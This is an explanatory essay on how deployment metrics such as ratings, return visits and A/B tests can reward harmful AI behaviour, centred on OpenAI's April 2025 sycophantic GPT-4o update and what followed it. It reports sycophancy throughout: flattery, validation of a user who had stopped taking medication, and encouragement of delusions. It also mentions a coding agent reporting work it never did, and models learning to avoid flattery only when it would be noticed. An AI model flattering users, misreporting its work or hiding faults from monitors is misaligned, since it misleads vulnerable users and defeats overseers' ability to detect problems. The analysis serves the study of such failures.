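# AI misbehaviour that deployment metrics register as success

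## How deployed AI is corrected, and which failures its metrics reward

Companies that run chatbots, recommendation systems and coding agents keep changing them after release. They judge the changes largely by deployment metrics, which are numbers computed from real use, such as the share of people who return the next day or the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. A metric-positive failure is behaviour that raises the metrics the developer watches while harming users or other people, or going against the developer's stated aims. For example, a chatbot that flatters people can get better ratings for it, a feed that people use compulsively has a high return rate, and a coding agent that reports work it never did may be credited with a completed task.

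These failures matter for AI safety because many safety plans rely on finding and fixing a system's faults after release, and a developer can only fix the faults it knows about. Tests before release don't cover everything that millions of people will do with a system, so developers expect to discover some faults in use. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, and promised to "keep moving quickly to fix issues and prevent harm".

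### The correction loop

Correction runs through five steps: release, collection of metrics, alarm, diagnosis and fix.

Developers usually release a new version to a small number of users first. OpenAI said in 2025 that it tests a new version of a ChatGPT model on fixed sets of prompts, has experienced staff try it, and runs safety evaluations. It then runs an A/B test on a small number of users. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, or arms. The control arm keeps the current version and the treatment arm gets the new one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the arms that is too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

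Whether an effect is too large to attribute to chance depends on the number of users. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 Microsoft paper by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, gives the standard error of an average over n independent users as σ/√n, where σ measures how much users differ from one another. Quadrupling the number of users therefore halves the error. By convention, an effect is statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, excludes zero. Companies have good reason to run these tests because their staff are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

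*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected metrics for a product in which people make AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each arm of a test typically got 10% of traffic, and the team read the results after a week. The team used two measures of success. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in that week in which a user engaged at all, and "engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The team deployed eight more versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them raised both measures.

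The team also used the same traffic for training. They trained small models to predict users' reactions, then used two of the predictions to pick examples for the next version to learn from: whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and whether they would give a thumbs-up. User signals therefore influenced both which version shipped and how its successor was trained.

Developers can learn of a problem from a falling metric or from complaints. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, all of which Anthropic had resolved by April 20, 2026. The causes are not always this easy to isolate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, by Tibo and the team behind OpenAI's coding agent (2025), reports that a search for the cause of the agent's apparent decline found no single large fault, only a mixture of smaller ones and gradual shifts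 in behaviour.

A developer can correct a deployed model by rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), going back to an earlier version of the model, changing a setting, or retraining it. OpenAI did the first two within days in April 2025, after an update caused its model GPT-4o to flatter users.

### What the signals leave out

All of this depends on what the developer counts. Six signals do most of the work.

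| Signal | What the developer counts | What stays out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Clicks on thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether a pleasing answer was true or did damage later; everyone who never clicks |
| Side-by-side preferences | Which of two answers a user picks | Faults that both answers share; anything a user cannot judge by reading |
| Retention | Users who come back within a day, week or month | Why they came back |
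| Sessions | The number and length of visits | Whether a long visit was absorbing or frustrating |
| Accepted edits | A coding assistant's changes that the user keeps | Whether the user read the code; bugs that surface later |
| Task completion | Tasks that end with the mark "done" | Whether the work exists, if the mark rests on the agent's own report; rules the agent broke on the way |

Retention carries the most weight in consumer products, and developers disagree somewhat about what it means. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but adds that less time in the product often means it worked. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they "came for". That is a better aim, but no click shows whether it was met.

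In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) use engagement over seven days and a signal that is positive if a user opens a new session within six hours. They write that the target "is not user welfare". A user may return within six hours because the assistant helped, or because it didn't and the problem remains, and the signal is positive either way.

Session data have a similar ambiguity, which Kohavi and colleagues analysed for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An increase in searches per session may mean that people are having trouble finding the answer, but a decrease may mean either that they found it faster or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted the number to go down only if the user had completed the task, but they could not easily measure completion.

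### The launch rule

Most A/B tests track several metrics, so a company needs a rule for turning them into one decision. The usual rule is to ship a change if it raises the chosen metric without worsening any guardrail metrics, which are other metrics the company wants to protect. Spotify requires a significant improvement on at least one success metric and statistical evidence that the change hasn't worsened any guardrail metric by more than a tolerable amount.

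*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) defines "tolerable" using a margin, ε, that the company sets in advance. Let δ be the true average effect of the change on a metric for which higher is better. The data must rule out δ ≤ 0 for a success metric, but only δ ≤ −ε for a guardrail, so a guardrail can fall slightly without blocking the change. In the paper's example, a change meant to increase minutes of music has minutes of podcasts as its guardrail, so that the gain does not come at the podcasts' expense. Spotify also monitors both metrics, and the share of users whose app crashes, for deterioration.

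Each extra guardrail is another test that a good change can fail by bad luck. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company must design each test for higher power to keep the same chance of shipping good changes, which in practice means more users or a longer run. This gives companies a reason to use fewer guardrails, which cover fewer harms.

The rule does work for the harms on the list. Spotify reports in *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* that it rolls back 42% of experiments after a guardrail gets worse. An AI agent can also apply the rule. *AgentX* (2026) describes one that judges A/B tests of changes to a recommendation system, blocking a change after severe deterioration and escalating moderate cases. Its guardrail combines several business objectives into one score of lifetime value, so a loss on one objective can pass if gains on others outweigh it.

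The metric can also determine which versions get tested. Week-long experiments are scarce, so Li and colleagues built a system that predicts how a new version will affect engagement before any user sees it. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, it never predicted a significant rise where engagement significantly fell, or the reverse. Meta uses it to choose which training checkpoints and system prompts to test. Li and colleagues insist that it should inform human review and never decide a launch, and they warn that it could screen out a version that helps a small group of users but barely changes the overall metric.

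### Failures that lower the metric, leave it alone or raise it

Whether the loop catches a failure depends on what the failure does to the metric.

A metric-negative failure lowers the metric, so the correction loop works as intended. Version 12 of Meta's chat characters reduced engagement depth by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues traced the drop to overtraining against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic, far above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on the company's internal traffic. The team set a ceiling of 65% for later versions, and engagement rose again. Heavy use of emojis, which the team came to regard as inauthentic, had already jumped in version 11, but that version raised engagement depth by 18.2%. The correction the team describes came only after version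 12, when engagement had also fallen.

A metric-neutral failure does not change the metrics. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes the company's explanation of why it was slow to understand three bugs that made its model Claude worse. User complaints revealed a decline that the company's evaluations had missed, partly because a single mistake seldom stops Claude from finishing a task correctly. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations where things had gone wrong.

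A metric-positive failure raises the same metric that a change must raise to ship. The clearest early case is from Bing, where a bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Bing's leadership measured progress by query share and revenue, so the bug would have shipped under a launch rule based on those two goals.

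AI misbehaviour that deployment metrics register as success is an instance of Goodhart's law: once people use a measure as a target, it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure.

The remedy at Bing was a better metric. Kohavi and colleagues recommended trying to increase sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come more often. This is plausible for a search engine, since people who get bad results can go to a competitor. It is much less plausible for a product that people use compulsively, or for a chatbot that someone in distress has come to depend on, where more sessions may be a symptom of the problem. An alert for falling sessions will miss such a failure wherever its threshold is set. The developer has to learn of it some other way, such as from a tester who finds the behaviour odd or a user who complains.

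### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A company gives one million users its current chatbot and another million a warmer version. In the control arm 40% of users return on a given day, and in the treatment arm 41%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07 percentage points. A gain of one full point is some fourteen times that, so chance cannot explain it. No guardrail moves, and the company ships the warmer version.

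Suppose the warmer version seriously harmed 500 of its million users, for instance by encouraging delusions, and all 500 quit when they would otherwise have returned that day. Their departure would lower the return rate by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than one standard error and a twentieth of the gain. A bigger experiment would not reveal the harm, because it would only measure the net change more precisely, and the net change would still be a rise.

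If the 500 users instead come back more often because they have grown dependent on the chatbot, they raise the return rate. If all of them return on a day when about 41% would have done so anyway, they add roughly 0.03 points, and the harm is counted as part of the improvement.

Groups of this size are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The invented 500 are 0.05%. The estimates include signs of distress from any cause, so they do not measure harm done by the chatbot. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI supplements usage measurements with pre-deployment tests on cases chosen for their difficulty.

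Rarity is an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Suppose the invented company builds a crude detector that catches all 500 harmed users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In the treatment arm it flags about 10,500 people, nearly all by mistake, so it is poor at identifying the individuals who need help. But it flags about 10,000 in the control arm, and the difference of 500 is three and a half standard errors, so the experiment contained enough information to expose the harm. Someone would still have had to think of that harm beforehand, build the detector and make its count a guardrail with a strict margin. If the company tolerated a rise of 0.1 percentage points in flagged users, the warmer version would still pass.

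## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version praised users excessively and agreed with almost anything they told it. The update had done better than the other candidates in an A/B test before release.

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. It published the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* during the rollback, and on May 2 it published a longer post on what it had missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, and their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes much of what happened inside the company.

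The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests. Some answers were merely silly. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) quotes a user who asked for an estimate of his IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users chose these screenshots because they were striking, so they don't show how common such answers were.

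The behaviour also broke the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should act. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the Spec's instruction that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated that model for launch.

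Training an update takes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and one or more reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. When an answer scores high on some signals and low on others, their relative weights determine whether it becomes more or less likely.

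The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

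A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless individually can have this effect together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one, and three separate changes each give the flattering answer an extra 4 points. The candid answer still leads by 6 points with any one change and by 2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, so training pushes the model towards flattery. An engineer who tested each change alone would miss the reversal, which would appear only if someone tested the combined model for sycophancy.

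OpenAI did not disclose what its primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had, so outsiders cannot check this explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the clicks this way, after collecting them for a couple of years. But the company's first post describes thumbs clicks as a routine part of how it teaches its models, so the new part may have been the separate reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data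 at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

In addition to training, the system prompt may have contributed to the flattery. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the first repair. The earlier prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe" and adapt to their tone. The later one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But OpenAI replaced the whole model a day after rewriting the prompt, which suggests it didn't think the prompt was the only cause.

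### What each review found

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out.

HH had first passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of test prompts to cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour.

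OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help to hurt others. They also covered the model's answers about high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. A model could pass all of these evaluations and still tell an ordinary user that a bad business plan is brilliant. OpenAI also evaluated deception and hallucination (invented facts), but it used those evaluations more to track progress than to block a release.

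No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on models emotionally, but had not made that research part of the process. OpenAI can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec already included a rule against it.

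A test might not have settled the matter, though. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them. Someone would also have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much.

HH clearly won the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI said only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Neither account gives the size of the effect.

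The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looks. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, and it lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the metrics it reads in an A/B test, alongside side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A good rating in the test would therefore show that the training had worked, but not that users were better off. Side-by-side preferences have much the same weakness, since a user who enjoys praise can reward it there too. The daily return rate was a separate measurement, and it also rose.

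The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether its behaviour fits the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that some testers found the model slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style. It also says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

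Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI doesn't count a discussion on Slack as a formal flag. But if the employees remember correctly, people inside the company had identified and named the fault before the launch.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with positive evaluations and A/B test results solely because its testers felt uneasy about it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

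The decision follows from the usual launch rule. HH improved user preference and daily return rates. The testers' unease was not a guardrail metric because it was not measured as a number and had no set margin that HH could exceed.

The Model Behavior team was judging whether HH behaved as the company wanted, which no A/B test could measure. Microsoft's staff often misjudged which ideas would work, which is some reason to distrust staff impressions, but that evidence applies less here because the team was not predicting whether users would like HH. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

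By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year and oversaw the update, told the Times that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial at the time because researchers saw little reason to care about usage.

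Georgetown Law also cites OpenAI's loss of many safety researchers over the previous year and its cuts to the time and resources for safety testing as possible causes. These may have made the company slower to build a sycophancy test, but they don't explain why it overrode the people who noticed a problem. OpenAI also hasn't said who approved the launch, which Georgetown Law lists as an open question.

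### Why users liked HH in the test and hated it after release

The complaints that followed the release seem to contradict the A/B test. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, offered one explanation. She compared HH to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but failed after its launch. She guessed that people prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but grow sick of flattery when every answer contains it.

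Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, suggests instead that most ChatGPT users accept flattery as long as it isn't too obvious, while an influential minority wants the model to challenge them. That minority is also closest to OpenAI and the most likely to complain where the company will see it.

Piper wrote before the Times reported that users given HH were also more likely to come back daily. If users had quickly tired of the flattery, some should have stopped coming back during the test, so the return data fit Romero's explanation somewhat better. But OpenAI hasn't said how long the test ran, and a short one could have missed a slow reaction. If Romero is right, HH was still doing well on OpenAI's metrics the day OpenAI withdrew it.

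### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations.

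The same Friday, a user wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and The Star reports that Altman agreed and said he would fix it. Over the weekend, people posted dozens of examples. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential.

On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that recent updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised fixes, some of them that day. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was much faster than replacing the model. On Monday it started the full rollback, and the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room to find the cause. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman announced that it was complete for free users and would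 probably reach paying users later that day.

OpenAI corrected this quickly by software standards, but the sycophantic version was the default for all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users for at least two days before the first fix.

### What raised the alarm

OpenAI writes that it spent the two days after the release monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. By this account, the company's process for catching and correcting problems worked as designed, but a little late. Hill and Valentino-DeVries begin with the complaints, reporting that the most vocal users hated the new model, HH, right away and that by Sunday the company had decided to drop it.

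The dates suggest that public complaints alerted OpenAI first. Altman acknowledged the problem on Friday, the day the rollout finished and well before the two days of monitoring were over. OpenAI's first post also ends by thanking everyone who had spoken up. The company may well have seen something in its internal data too, but it has never said which signal changed, and neither account reports a fall in ratings or return visits. The phrase "user feedback" doesn't settle the question, because it covers both angry posts on X and clicks on a thumbs-down button.

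OpenAI gave a more specific reason for a rollback six weeks later. On June 6, 2025, it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. According to the release notes, automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI already counted those flags, so a rise could trigger an alarm, but it had no comparable count of flattery in April.

In March, before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails had alerted the company to the new behaviour. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs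 of psychological distress. The people who sent the emails were enthusiastic about ChatGPT and would have looked like satisfied users in the metrics.

Public complaints exposed the problem in April because the flattery was blatant enough for users to mock. They are a poor way to detect subtler flattery, which people may believe. Adler told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". Users would then stop complaining even though the model was still sycophantic.

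### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to its late March version, which staff called GG. Both of OpenAI's posts describe GG as more balanced. But Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG.

Other evidence supports his account. Romero dates the first serious warnings about ChatGPT's growing sycophancy to roughly ten days before the outcry, when GG was the default, although some of those who complained may have been in HH's test group. The user who wrote to Altman on release day had also noticed the problem "lately". The March emails are weaker evidence, because OpenAI released GG only on March 27 and many of the emails may be about versions before GG.

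OpenAI kept GG rather than going back further because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. A rollback replaces the entire model, so the company would have had to train another version to remove GG's flattery and keep its coding skill, which takes much longer than a day. GG had also been a success with users by at least one public measure. Willison (2025) noted in March that it went straight to second place on its release on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

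The A/B test presumably used GG, the current version, as its control. If GG was already sycophantic, the test could reveal only the additional flattery in HH. A company that judges each update against the last can drift a long way in small steps that each look acceptable, and rolling back one version undoes only the latest step.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise on May 2 was to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It said its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH.

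The company also said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments generally;
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing in the final decision;
- evaluate more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a new version in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

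In its first post OpenAI had also promised to change the training, to let users choose among several default personalities, and to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal.

OpenAI's promise to let behaviour concerns block a launch addresses the April mistake most directly, because it allows qualitative judgements to overrule favourable metrics. But it still relies on discretion, since OpenAI named no threshold and no person with a veto. In a future launch, the company could again have to choose between favourable metrics and the concerns of a few testers.

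Measuring long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy. It would help if users come to regret flattery after a few weeks, but it would do little for people who remain pleased with a model that misleads them, and HH had won on both immediate preference and daily return. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

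Georgetown Law found at the end of July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. Outsiders could judge the promised fixes only by the models OpenAI released next.

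## OpenAI's models after the rollback

OpenAI rolled back one version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it kept training models on user feedback and tracking its daily user count. Over the next year it made ChatGPT's default model less sycophantic, then came under pressure from customers and competitors to make it warmer and more popular again. OpenAI gave in to only some of this pressure.

### How GPT-4o learned from users' choices

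*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traces GPT-4o's popularity to a kind of training that began well before the April update. The Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reprints as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, relies largely on unnamed people who worked on the model.

Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, using a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". OpenAI was already using LUPO on GPT-4o before releasing the model in May 2024, so the model already owed much of its success to training on what users liked when OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal in April 2025.

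The journalists don't give the formula behind LUPO. A common method for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that a user prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight user preference for flattery into a strong habit in the model. If users pick a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time, the flattering answer's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training maximizes the average score of the model's answers minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. The best solution multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, a model that flattered in half its answers before training would flatter in 88% of them afterward.

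Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version that OpenAI put on the LM Arena leaderboard did far better than staff had expected. Visitors to the leaderboard make the same kind of side-by-side choice that OpenAI had used in training. One person who worked on the model said this kind of training lets a developer "max out the score".

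The number of daily users rose too. Another insider remembered the increase as "a 'wow' bump", far more than merely significant. Schechner and colleagues give no figure, and GPT-4o's ability to handle audio and images may also have attracted people. In staff meetings and on Slack, OpenAI managers praised GPT-4o's contribution to daily use. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because the model was so successful with users.

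### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy in spring 2025 and put more people and money into the problem. It says it also adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence future models too much. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable".

Outside tests supported the claim that GPT-5 was safer, at least for people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models in October. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, and its advice suited the condition. It missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. A lab at MIT also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises,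 but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Both weaknesses mostly concern heavy users, whose visits contribute most to OpenAI's usage figures. The tests focused on mental health, so they provide less evidence about everyday flattery.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours of removing it, but only for paying subscribers. One user told Altman on Reddit that he should see people's strong bonds with GPT-4o as "a measure of success".

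OpenAI learned of the flattery in April largely because users complained about it. In August, other users complained that it was gone, and the company listened to them too. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to correct sycophancy, because users can demand more flattery as well as less.

Some people wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than flattery. OpenAI later said that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Limiting the old model to subscribers reduced the number of people exposed to it. But it let those most attached to GPT-4o keep using it, and they may have included some of the people most at risk.

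### The growth target and the December memo

By mid-October 2025 Altman thought ChatGPT could safely become friendlier. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

That month Nick Turley declared another "code orange", this time over competition. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

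OpenAI could pursue that goal without making ChatGPT more sycophantic. Fidji Simo, who led its product work, wanted to make the chatbot faster and more reliable and to get people to discover its existing features. Still, the target used the same metric that had jumped when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices.

In December Altman asked for more use of that method. After Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November, he declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. In his memo, he made improving the model through "better use of user signals" the top priority, and gave first place on LM Arena as an example of a goal. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and can lead it to mirror their tone.

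Schechner and colleagues read "better use" as an order to rely more on one-click feedback from users rather than evaluations by professionals, though it could also mean filtering the signals more carefully. Altman's example supports their reading, because a model rises in LM Arena's rankings by winning votes. By their account, he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from the engagement it brought.

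OpenAI denies that it has gone back to seeking users' approval. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without being too agreeable. She did not say how much weight the company gives each, or what happens when experts and users disagree, as they did in April 2025.

The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Another spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that OpenAI wants to help users thrive, and repeated its view that return visits are a sign of usefulness. OpenAI's own research gives some reason to doubt that view. Its staff and researchers at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people whom they asked to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social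 outcomes. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness or distress as well as a cause, but either way it is poor evidence that a user is thriving.

OpenAI adopted some safeguards that could reduce use. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. The company also redirects some conversations to models it considers safer, searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if a child appears to be planning self-harm. It says an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut the rate of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%. It also kept GPT-5 as the default even while Turley was telling staff that users weren't warming to it.

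### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did so, according to its release notes. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products through OpenAI's API.

The announcement does not mention sycophancy or harm to users. OpenAI says that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the qualities people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand if it includes free users, who could not choose the model. It may also represent a lot of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's audience at hundreds of millions a day, and if it were 300 million, 0.1% would be 300,000.

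Some users protested again. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wrote that any model can say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o made them feel it. A small group begged Altman to keep the model.

OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.3 Instant also reflected user feedback on tone and conversational flow, and that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks.

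A model can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by breaking bad news kindly. But users who ask for more warmth may also be asking for more agreement, and a developer needs a separate test to tell which it has supplied. The retirement announcement gives no figures comparing how often GPT-4o and its successors flatter people.

### What the lawsuits allege about engagement

Families of people who killed themselves or became delusional began suing OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

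The two journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. OpenAI maintains that it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises and whether those affected would have become ill anyway. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

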